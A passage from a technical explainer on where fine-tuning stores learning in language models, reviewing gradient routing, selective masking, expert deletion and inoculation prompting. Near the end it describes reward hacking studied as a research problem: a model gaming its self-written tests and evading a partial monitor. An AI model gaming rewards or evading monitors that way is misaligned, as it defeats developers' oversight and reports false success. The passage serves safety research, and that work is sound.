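where μ is the smallest curvature along the directions of the update, measured by the same Fisher information that EWC uses. This limit is useful only if μ isn't close to zero. Large models have many directions in which the weights can move without much effect on the output, as the experiments with evolution strategies showed. A small change in behaviour therefore doesn't guarantee a small change in the weights.

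The proofs for the second part show that no small update, including one from supervised fine-tuning, can rotate the principal directions far or change their strength much, so they don't show that anything steers reinforcement learning away from those directions.

The experiments provide better evidence for steering. Zhu and colleagues reduced each weight matrix to its strongest directions and called the largest entries of the result principal weights. Reinforcement learning changed fewer principal weights than expected by chance, and more of the smallest weights in the original matrix. But rounding alone would favour changes to small weights, and it probably also partly explains why fewer principal weights changed, since these tend to be large. When the researchers excluded principal weights that were small, the overlap between the remaining principal weights and the changed weights dropped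 even further.

They also chose some weights before training and froze the rest. The table shows the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four sets of mathematics problems:

| Weights that could change | Share of weights | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4% | 58.6% |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8% | 55.4% |
| All except principal | 50% | 55.4% | 56.9% |
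| Small | 59% | 56.7% | 57.8% |
| Small or not principal | 74% | 56.2% | 58.4% |
| Random | 74% | 55.3% | 56.9% |

Training only the principal weights gave the worst results, as the theory predicts. But training a random 74% of the weights came within 1.7 points of full training after 500 steps, and training the carefully chosen 74% did only 1.5 points better than that. Gaps this small could also come from differences between training runs. So the success of the subnetwork that Mukherjee and colleagues retrained is weaker evidence that its particular weights were special, especially since they could identify those weights only after full training.

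### The rotation experiment

Zhu and colleagues offer another experiment as causal evidence that the pretrained model steers the updates. They rotated some of the attention weights in two layers of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. In one of these layers they also reordered the attention heads, units that work in parallel. They made a matching change elsewhere in the layer each time, so the model still computed exactly the same function. They then trained the model and compared the positions of the weights that training changed with those from an ordinary run. The overlap fell to the level of chance in the two altered layers and stayed high in the others.

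This is good evidence that the positions depend on the pretrained weights and not just on the architecture or the training data. But it doesn't distinguish the theory from simple rounding, because a rotation changes the sizes of individual weights even though it leaves the model's function the same. For example, a step of 0.000003 changes the stored value of a weight of 0.0001 but not that of a weight of 0.02. If we rotate the pair by 45 degrees, both weights become about 0.014, and the same step changes neither stored value.

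Reordering the heads is even harder to interpret. Even if training changed the same weights as before, they would be in different positions, so a comparison by position would not detect the match. A more informative experiment would rotate the weights, train in 32-bit precision, and rotate the changes back before comparing them.

### Were the comparisons with supervised fine-tuning fair?

Mukherjee and colleagues used public models for their main comparison, so they couldn't match the learning rates or the number of steps. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) lists the learning rates for some of these models. The supervised models used 0.000002 to 0.00002, and the KTO model with 96% of its weights unchanged used 0.0000005. By the rule of thumb, changing a weight of 0.01 takes about 2 steps in the same direction at the highest of these rates and about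 80 at the lowest. Zhu and colleagues included one pair of models with similar mathematics performance after supervised and reinforcement learning, but the learning rates and numbers of steps may still have differed.

Mukherjee and colleagues thought reinforcement learning left most weights unchanged mainly because the training data closely matched what the model would produce anyway. When they fine-tuned a model on its own correct answers, 91.2% of the weights stayed the same. DPO on unfamiliar data left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the penalty for diverging from the original model made little difference, lowering the share of unchanged weights from 69.8% to 68.8%.

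One explanation for small weight changes is that a model needs little change to learn from text to which it already assigns high probability. This would be convincing for plain gradient descent, where small gradients produce small updates, but Adam largely removes the effect of the gradient's overall size. Familiar text could still produce smaller changes under Adam if its gradients pointed in less consistent directions, so that successive steps cancelled out.

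Piskorz and colleagues tested the role of the data directly. They used distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities for each next token. In one version the student wrote the training text (on-policy), and in the other the teacher wrote it (off-policy). They trained every student for 150 steps and repeated each run with three random seeds. For students with 1 billion parameters, the results at two learning rates were:

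| Learning rate | Weights unchanged | Change in average score on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 85.3–89.6% | At most 1.3 points |
| 0.00005 | 51.9–60.0% | A loss of 11.2–14.0 points |

These ranges include both sources of text. With everything else matched, training on the teacher's text left at least as many weights unchanged as training on the student's own text. This is strong evidence that learning from a model's own outputs doesn't by itself produce sparse changes. But a teacher guided the students on every token, and teachers and students came from the same model family, so the result might not hold for reinforcement learning or for supervised data that is much further from the model's own outputs.

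Another matched comparison, *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025), found that the training method does make a difference. With the same learning rate and amount of data, supervised learning moved the weights much further than reinforcement learning did, though the same amount of data doesn't necessarily mean the same number of updates. Randomly undoing half of the supervised changes lowered accuracy only from 29.3% to 28.4%, while undoing changes from reinforcement learning caused a clear drop.

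Rounding is the immediate reason most stored values don't change at a given step, and the learning rate strongly affects how many eventually do. The training method and data may also matter, mainly by determining whether successive updates add up or cancel. The pretrained weights affect which stored values change, at least through their sizes. It is still uncertain whether reinforcement learning also avoids the principal directions for some other reason.

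### RL's Razor and forgetting

A model that changes fewer stored weights might seem likely to forget less. *RL's Razor* reports that reinforcement learning did forget less than supervised fine-tuning, even when both reached the same accuracy on the new task. But Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to a smaller change in the model's outputs. They found that forgetting depended on the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task, KL(original ‖ new). They also argue that, among the many ways to solve a task, reinforcement learning favours those close to the original model. That argument uses the divergence in the other direction, which generally has a different value:

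KL(new ‖ original) = Σ new probability × log(new probability / original probability)

where the sum is over all possible outputs.

For example, a question might have two correct answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C. The original model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. An idealized form of reinforcement learning removes C and keeps the proportions of A and B, which gives 0.86 and 0.14. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that always use B gives B a probability of 1. Both models are always right, but this second divergence is 0.36 after reinforcement learning and 2.30 after supervised fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues explain that supervised data can pull a model towards outputs far from its original ones, while reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of answers the model already gives.

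*Retaining by Doing* (2025) supports part of this. GRPO caused less divergence and less forgetting than the supervised methods. Supervised fine-tuning on text the model produced during reinforcement learning also reduced forgetting. However, larger divergence didn't always come with more forgetting. The correlation between the two across all the models, methods and datasets was only 0.52, so a linear relationship accounts for about a quarter of the variation in forgetting.

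Piskorz and colleagues raise a stronger objection to the idea that a model forgets less because it learns from its own outputs. In their experiments, the source of the text affected forgetting much less than the learning rate did. With one of their two distillation losses, the lower learning rate prevented most of the forgetting with almost no effect on the students' accuracy, which was 71% to 73% at both rates. A comparison between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning therefore can't show which method inherently forgets less unless it controls for the learning rate. Forgetting may still be linked to divergence, because a higher learning rate may also move the outputs further from the original model's.

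### Changed weights and learned functions

You can't identify a learned function from the set of changed weights alone, because that set depends on the number format. Hu and colleagues measured a run in which the same training changed 99.5% of the weights in 32-bit precision and 0.6% in bfloat16. The unchanged weights also still contribute to the new behaviour. If a model computes y = a·b·x and training changes only a, the output still depends on b.

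To show that a new behaviour had its own module, researchers would have to find a subset of the weight changes that they could undo to remove that behaviour without affecting much else. Even a complete record of the changes wouldn't be enough, because restoring every changed weight would simply bring back the original model. If the training had improved the model's algebra and also made its answers shorter, both effects would disappear together.

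## Can the place where learning is stored be chosen?

Designers can choose which weights training changes. The simplest way is to freeze the rest, so that the optimizer doesn't update them. This doesn't limit which behaviours change, because the unfrozen weights still help to compute many functions.

Low-rank adapters (LoRA), which came up earlier as a way to limit forgetting, train two thin matrices, A and B, next to a layer's frozen weight matrix W. The layer then uses

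W + B·A

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and the rank is 8, A and B together contain 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. Deleting the adapter, B·A, restores the original model exactly. But while the adapter is in place, it can affect the model's output on almost any input. Training on insecure code caused emergent misalignment even with rank-1 adapters.

Deleting an adapter removes everything it learned, good and bad. To delete only some of it, designers have to train different weights on different data.

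### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a way to do this in three steps:

1. Label examples of whatever the model should later lose.
2. During training, apply a gradient mask so that these examples train a chosen region of the network.
3. After training, delete that region.

The whole network still processes every example, and only the backward pass changes. In the notation used earlier for backpropagation, the error at hidden unit i becomes

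δ_i = φ′(z_i) · Σ_j α_ji · w_ji · δ_j

The designer chooses α for each connection and each example. Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary backpropagation, and setting an α to 0 blocks the error on that connection for that example.

In the smallest case, the output is (r + f)·x, where f is the removable weight and r stays. Both weights start at 0, the input is 1 and the target is 1. If every training example has a label, only f learns. It rises to 1, and deleting it returns the output to 0.

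Cloud and colleagues first tried to remove an ability from a language model with 28 million parameters. They trained it on children's stories and labelled those that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands, about a fifth of the total. They added extra neurons, routed selected words from the labelled stories to those neurons, and deleted the neurons after training. A few steps of training on the other stories then repaired some of the damage.

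When every woodland story was labelled, data filtering, which means training a new model without those stories, still protected best against relearning. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the ability than filtering did, even after the researchers retrained the model on 64 woodland stories. Gradient routing also raised the loss on the other stories, and routing more data raised it further.

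They also trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "DNA" and "virus", to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. After deleting these units, they trained the model briefly on general web text, then on two documents about hazardous biology. Its loss rose by these amounts:

| Test text | After deletion | After both rounds of training |
|---|---|---|
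| Hazardous biology | 1.69 | 0.18 |
| The same, ignoring the 20 tokens | 1.64 | 0.17 |
| General web text | 1.94 | 0.03 |

The second row shows that the effect went beyond the 20 tokens. But deleting the region at first hurt performance on general text more than on biology, so the region was far from being specific to biology, and the selective effect appeared only after the repair.

### Where unlabelled examples are learned

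The main argument for routing, rather than filtering out data labelled as unwanted, is that labels are never complete. Filtering misses unlabelled examples of the same kind, but with routing these also tend to train the removable region. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption.

The example with r and f shows how a designer could choose where learning is stored. If only half the examples have labels, every example trains f but only the unlabelled half train r, so f learns twice as fast and ends at 0.67, while r ends at 0.33. If the designer filtered out the labelled half instead, r would learn from the unlabelled half alone and reach 1. The effect is stronger with more layers. If r and f are each the product of two weights that start at 0.1, the equations are the same as in the race between pathways, and r ends at only 0.095.

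In a model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed the token "California" to one dimension of the model's internal activity. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. Adding a number to that dimension made the model write about California.

They also tested absorption with reinforcement learning. An agent moved around a 5-by-5 grid containing a diamond and a ghost. They wanted it to reach the diamond, but the training program could detect which of the two it had reached only on squares under observation, and the agent's input showed which squares those were. The agent's network had one expert for diamonds and one for ghosts. When the program detected which one the agent had reached, it trained only the matching expert and a gate that selected it. In all other episodes, it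 trained the whole network with REINFORCE.

After training, the researchers used only the diamond expert. With 5% of squares under observation, it did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much observation. Punishing the agent for reaching observed ghosts worked less well, because the agent learned to avoid those ghosts but still went to unobserved ones nearby. The diamond expert could move around sensibly on its own, but Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that not every system will still function sensibly after part of it is deleted.

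### Training the other weights to work alone

Deleting a region can harm abilities that were meant to be stored elsewhere. Suppose f has already reached 0.5 when the network trains on an ordinary example with a target of 1. The error disappears once r reaches 0.5, so deleting f leaves an output of 0.5 instead of 1. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) calls this co-adaptation and reports it in a language model trained with gradient masks, where deleting the removable neurons did more damage to performance on new text as training went on.

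Another weakness of Cloud and colleagues' masks is that they block the errors of units rather than the gradients of weights. Setting a hidden unit's error to zero protects the weights into that unit but not the weights out of it, whose gradients depend on errors in the next layer. It also removes the part of earlier layers' error that would have come back through the unit.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, addressed both problems with selective gradient masking (SGTM). It calculates all the gradients normally and then sets those of the protected weights to zero. It treats the training data in three ways:

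- Examples labelled as unwanted run through the whole network but change only the removable weights.
- Examples labelled as safe run with the removable weights set to zero, so the other weights learn to work without them.
- All other examples train the whole network in the ordinary way.

In the first experiment, a model with 64 million parameters learned from children's stories in English and Spanish. The researchers then removed its Spanish by deleting a region made up of one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units in each layer. They had deliberately left some Spanish stories unlabelled, and they measured leakage by comparing the Spanish that remained after deletion with what an ordinary model would learn from a given amount of Spanish text.

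When 20% of the Spanish data was unlabelled, the model retained as much Spanish after deletion as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 Spanish tokens. The unlabelled data contained 144 million tokens, so the leakage was 0.7%. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. These figures may be too low, because deletion can make a model assign extremely low probabilities to Spanish words even if it still knows some Spanish. The researchers corrected for this in their other results but not in the leakage figures.

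The researchers also found direct evidence of absorption. When they ran Spanish text through a trained model without any mask, the text produced much larger gradients, relative to the size of the weights, in the removable region than elsewhere.

The second experiment removed biology knowledge from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. It compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table gives the compute penalty, which is how much less computation an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. The goal is a high penalty on biology and a low one on everything else.

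| Method | Biology | Related subjects | Other subjects | Steps to relearn biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 325 |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 350 |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% | 350 |

The filtered models have negative penalties for other subjects because their training used the saved computation on more text about those subjects. After RMU, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity on unwanted text, the model relearned its biology in only 50 steps. The SGTM model took as long to relearn it as the strictly filtered model, but part of this may reflect its slightly worse general performance. In the later stages, it relearned at a similar rate to a weakly filtered model that was equally undertrained.

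SGTM also has a drawback for developers who want to offer trusted users the full model, because the model was poor at biology even before deletion. Its compute penalty was 85%, though weaker masks reduced this.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested routing on models with up to 5 billion parameters. Text on each specialist subject, such as virology or nuclear physics, trained its own small module, and some batches also trained the shared core. When every text had a label, routing worked about as well as training a core without these subjects, freezing it and adding LoRA adapters. When half the labels were missing, in a test on a model with 800 million parameters, routing excluded the subjects much better than filtering or LoRA did. With the modules switched off, the routed model did only as well on those subjects as an ordinary model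 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for both filtering and LoRA. They don't know whether the separation would survive later training such as instruction tuning.

### Memorization sinks

Language models can memorize passages that appear many times in their training data, which is a problem if the passages are private or under copyright. Ghosal and colleagues first tried to confine such passages to certain neurons with gradient masks. The masks caused co-adaptation. They also made the model worse in general, because the other neurons no longer learned anything from the repeated text.

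In their alternative, every passage trains the shared neurons. Each passage also has an identifier that switches on its own set of extra neurons, called memorization sinks, whenever the passage appears. That set stays off for other passages.

General patterns recur across many passages, so the shared neurons keep learning them. The exact wording of one passage gets no such support, and training on other text partly erases it from the shared neurons. Suppose each appearance adds 1 unit of memorized detail to both the sinks and the shared neurons, and other text erases 90% of the shared part before the next appearance. After ten appearances, the sinks hold 10 units and the shared neurons about 1.1. (Real learning would slow down as the error shrank.)

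Ghosal and colleagues trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on web text and repeated children's stories. In ordinary training, the loss on the repeated stories was about 200 times lower than on stories the model hadn't seen. Switching off the sinks closed over half of this gap, and the model did as well on new text as an ordinarily trained one. However, a substantial part of the memorization may still have been in the shared neurons. The method also requires identifying each repeated passage, although it still worked with errors in up to 10% of the identifiers.

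### Moving knowledge after pretraining

Routing during pretraining can't help with a model that already exists. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to move hazardous knowledge within finished mixture-of-experts models. Their method, REX, works as follows:

1. In each layer, find the eight experts that hazardous text uses most compared with general text. Copy them as new experts and weaken the originals.
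2. Train on both kinds of text. Hazardous text changes only the new experts, and general text changes only the old ones, with the new experts unavailable. Extra losses teach the router to send hazardous text to the new experts.
3. Delete the new experts, then use RMU to suppress what remains.

The table shows accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology where guessing would score 25%. The last two rows show accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of instructions that excluded life science.

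| Model tested | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| RMU on the original, without REX | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Fine-tuned with the new experts, which were then deleted | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| Fine-tuned without the new experts | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |

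Deleting the new experts left most of the knowledge in place. RMU suppressed much of what remained, but later training tends to undo this kind of suppression. Deleting the same number of random experts from Intern-S2 hardly changed its score, which indicates that the new experts did hold some of the knowledge.

Jin and colleagues emphasize the fifth row, in which the developer fine-tunes the model before deleting the experts. But someone who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts, so the last row is a better guide to what happens after release. In that row, Qwen3.5's score rose from 32.4% to 63.0% without any training on biology. This was still lower than the 78.8% for a model treated with RMU alone, so deleting the experts helped.

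REX also removed some useful knowledge. On the biology and health subjects of a general knowledge test, Intern-S2 scored 68.2% after REX, compared with 85.8% after RMU alone. When the researchers removed cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma 4, its score on school mathematics fell from 71.4% to 53.6%.

### Supplying the behaviour during training

Another approach leaves all the weights free to change but reduces the training signal that would teach them the unwanted behaviour. For example, suppose a model computes y = w·x + s, where w is a weight that starts at 0 and s is a number supplied from outside. The input x is 1 and the target for y is 1. If s is 1 during training, the error is zero and w doesn't change. Removing s afterwards brings the output back to 0.

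The amount supplied matters:

| s during training | w after training, and output once s is removed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 |

If s is too large, the weight learns the opposite behaviour. A negative s makes the weight learn more of the unwanted behaviour, because it has to offset the push away from it. This may explain why Drake and Eberstadt found more misalignment after pushing a model away from its misaligned direction during training.

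### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, s is an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour. The developer includes it in the training prompts and drops it when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers that were both playful and brief. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the model learned almost none of the brevity but almost as much playfulness as it did from neutral prompts.

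They also found that the more strongly a prompt brought out a trait before training, the less of it the model learned. In one case, the prompt brought out more of the trait than the training answers contained, and training then reduced the trait, as in the row where s is 1.5.

The model in the equation learns nothing if s is 1, but a language model can learn to show the behaviour only when prompted to. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in the other *Inoculation Prompting* paper, trained models on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." Without a system prompt, the models showed no emergent misalignment. With the system prompt "You are evil", they often did, and prompts about writing insecure code, or even secure code, also caused it.

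Some of this could be the ordinary effect of telling a model to be evil. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) therefore recommends subtracting the model's behaviour under the same prompt before fine-tuning. It also tests prompts that ought to be harmless, such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant", because earlier work had found that inoculation could turn these into triggers. In one of its setups, there was no clear new trigger after accounting for the original model's behaviour. But the ordinary effect of the prompt seems a less likely explanation for Tan and colleagues' prompt about secure code, which doesn't ask for anything bad.

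Inoculation also depends on identifying the examples that show the unwanted trait. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds the instruction only to selected examples. Missing some examples with the trait increased it after training at every error rate tested, while mistakenly including clean examples made little difference. The title also points to broader triggers and the loss of traits the developer wanted as risks of inoculating everything.

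### Preventative steering

Preventative steering supplies the behaviour through the model's internal activity. Researchers average this activity over answers that show a trait and over answers that don't, and use the difference as a steering vector. They add the vector to the model's activity during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues recommended preventative steering in 2025 because it preserved general knowledge. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) point out that the tests behind this recommendation measured only capability. They applied vectors for sycophancy and hallucination to three models and ran three safety benchmarks. Steering changed how often the models refused requests, and the size of the change depended on the trait. A vector that supplies one trait can evidently affect others, so training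 may also change the weights to compensate for these unintended effects.

### Routing and inoculation on the same task

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared these approaches on reward hacking, where a model earns reward in ways its developers didn't intend. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model had to solve number puzzles in code and return a test for its answer. It got the reward if its answer passed its own test, so it could cheat by returning a test that always passed or by removing a rule from the test. An automatic monitor could detect only the tests that always passed.

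Their method, GRAFT, trains two adapters on a frozen model. Attempts that the monitor flags change only the removable adapter, and other attempts change both. The model also practises a separate coding task with the removable adapter switched off. The results were:

- Without any intervention, the model learned to cheat in most attempts.
- Penalizing flagged attempts stopped the cheating that the monitor could detect, but the model removed the rule in about 26% of attempts.
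- Inoculation prompting and preventative steering reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it, and the models solved fewer puzzles than with GRAFT.
- With GRAFT, cheating fell to nearly zero after the deletion. Without the gradient masks, the model still cheated in about 22% of attempts.

Inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT when only half the prompts allowed cheating. GRAFT's success in the main experiment also provides little evidence about absorption. The full model learned the detectable cheat so well that the undetectable ones never emerged during training, and the removable adapter had nothing to absorb. In smaller experiments where undetected cheating did occur, GRAFT still suppressed it, but without the strong separation of gradients that Shilov and colleagues had reported. Skipping the practice with the adapter off reduced performance on the intended task to nearly zero in two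 of six environments.

In a further experiment, researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model on recordings of coding agents, many of which had cheated. When prompted to cheat, the GRAFT model never did, whereas the original model cheated on about 30% of tasks. Blocking updates can't explain why the GRAFT model's rate was lower than the original model's. Perhaps the removable adapter supplied too much of the behaviour and the other adapter learned to counteract it, as happens to w when s is 1.5. The researchers trained only one model with each method, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

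### Can a model learn what the mask blocks?

A gradient mask guarantees only that certain examples don't directly change certain weights. Those weights can still learn the same ability from other data. In one of Roland and colleagues' experiments, a model trained with stories about deadlines filtered out did as well on those stories as an ordinary model 65% of the way through training. The routed model, with the module for those stories switched off, did as well as an ordinary model 61% of the way through. Much of what a model needs to predict a story about a deadline is ordinary English, which the weights can still learn from other stories when the deadline stories are masked.

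The best way to check whether an ability has been deleted is to compare the model with one that never saw the data, both immediately and after the same amount of relearning. Shilov and colleagues warn that even a model that matches it on both tests may be able to use the information if someone puts it in the prompt.

In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether blocking updates in the most important places prevents learning. They started with a 2-billion-parameter model that had not been trained on facts about 20 fictional authors. They trained a disposable copy on some of the facts to see which internal channels changed most. They then trained the original model on other facts about the same authors while blocking updates through the 10% of channels in each layer that had changed most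 in the copy.

Blocking updates to the selected channels reduced what the model learned by only 24%. Blocking the same number of random channels had less effect, so the selected channels did matter. But the researchers also scaled up the remaining updates to keep the total size of each step the same, which probably helped the other weights compensate.
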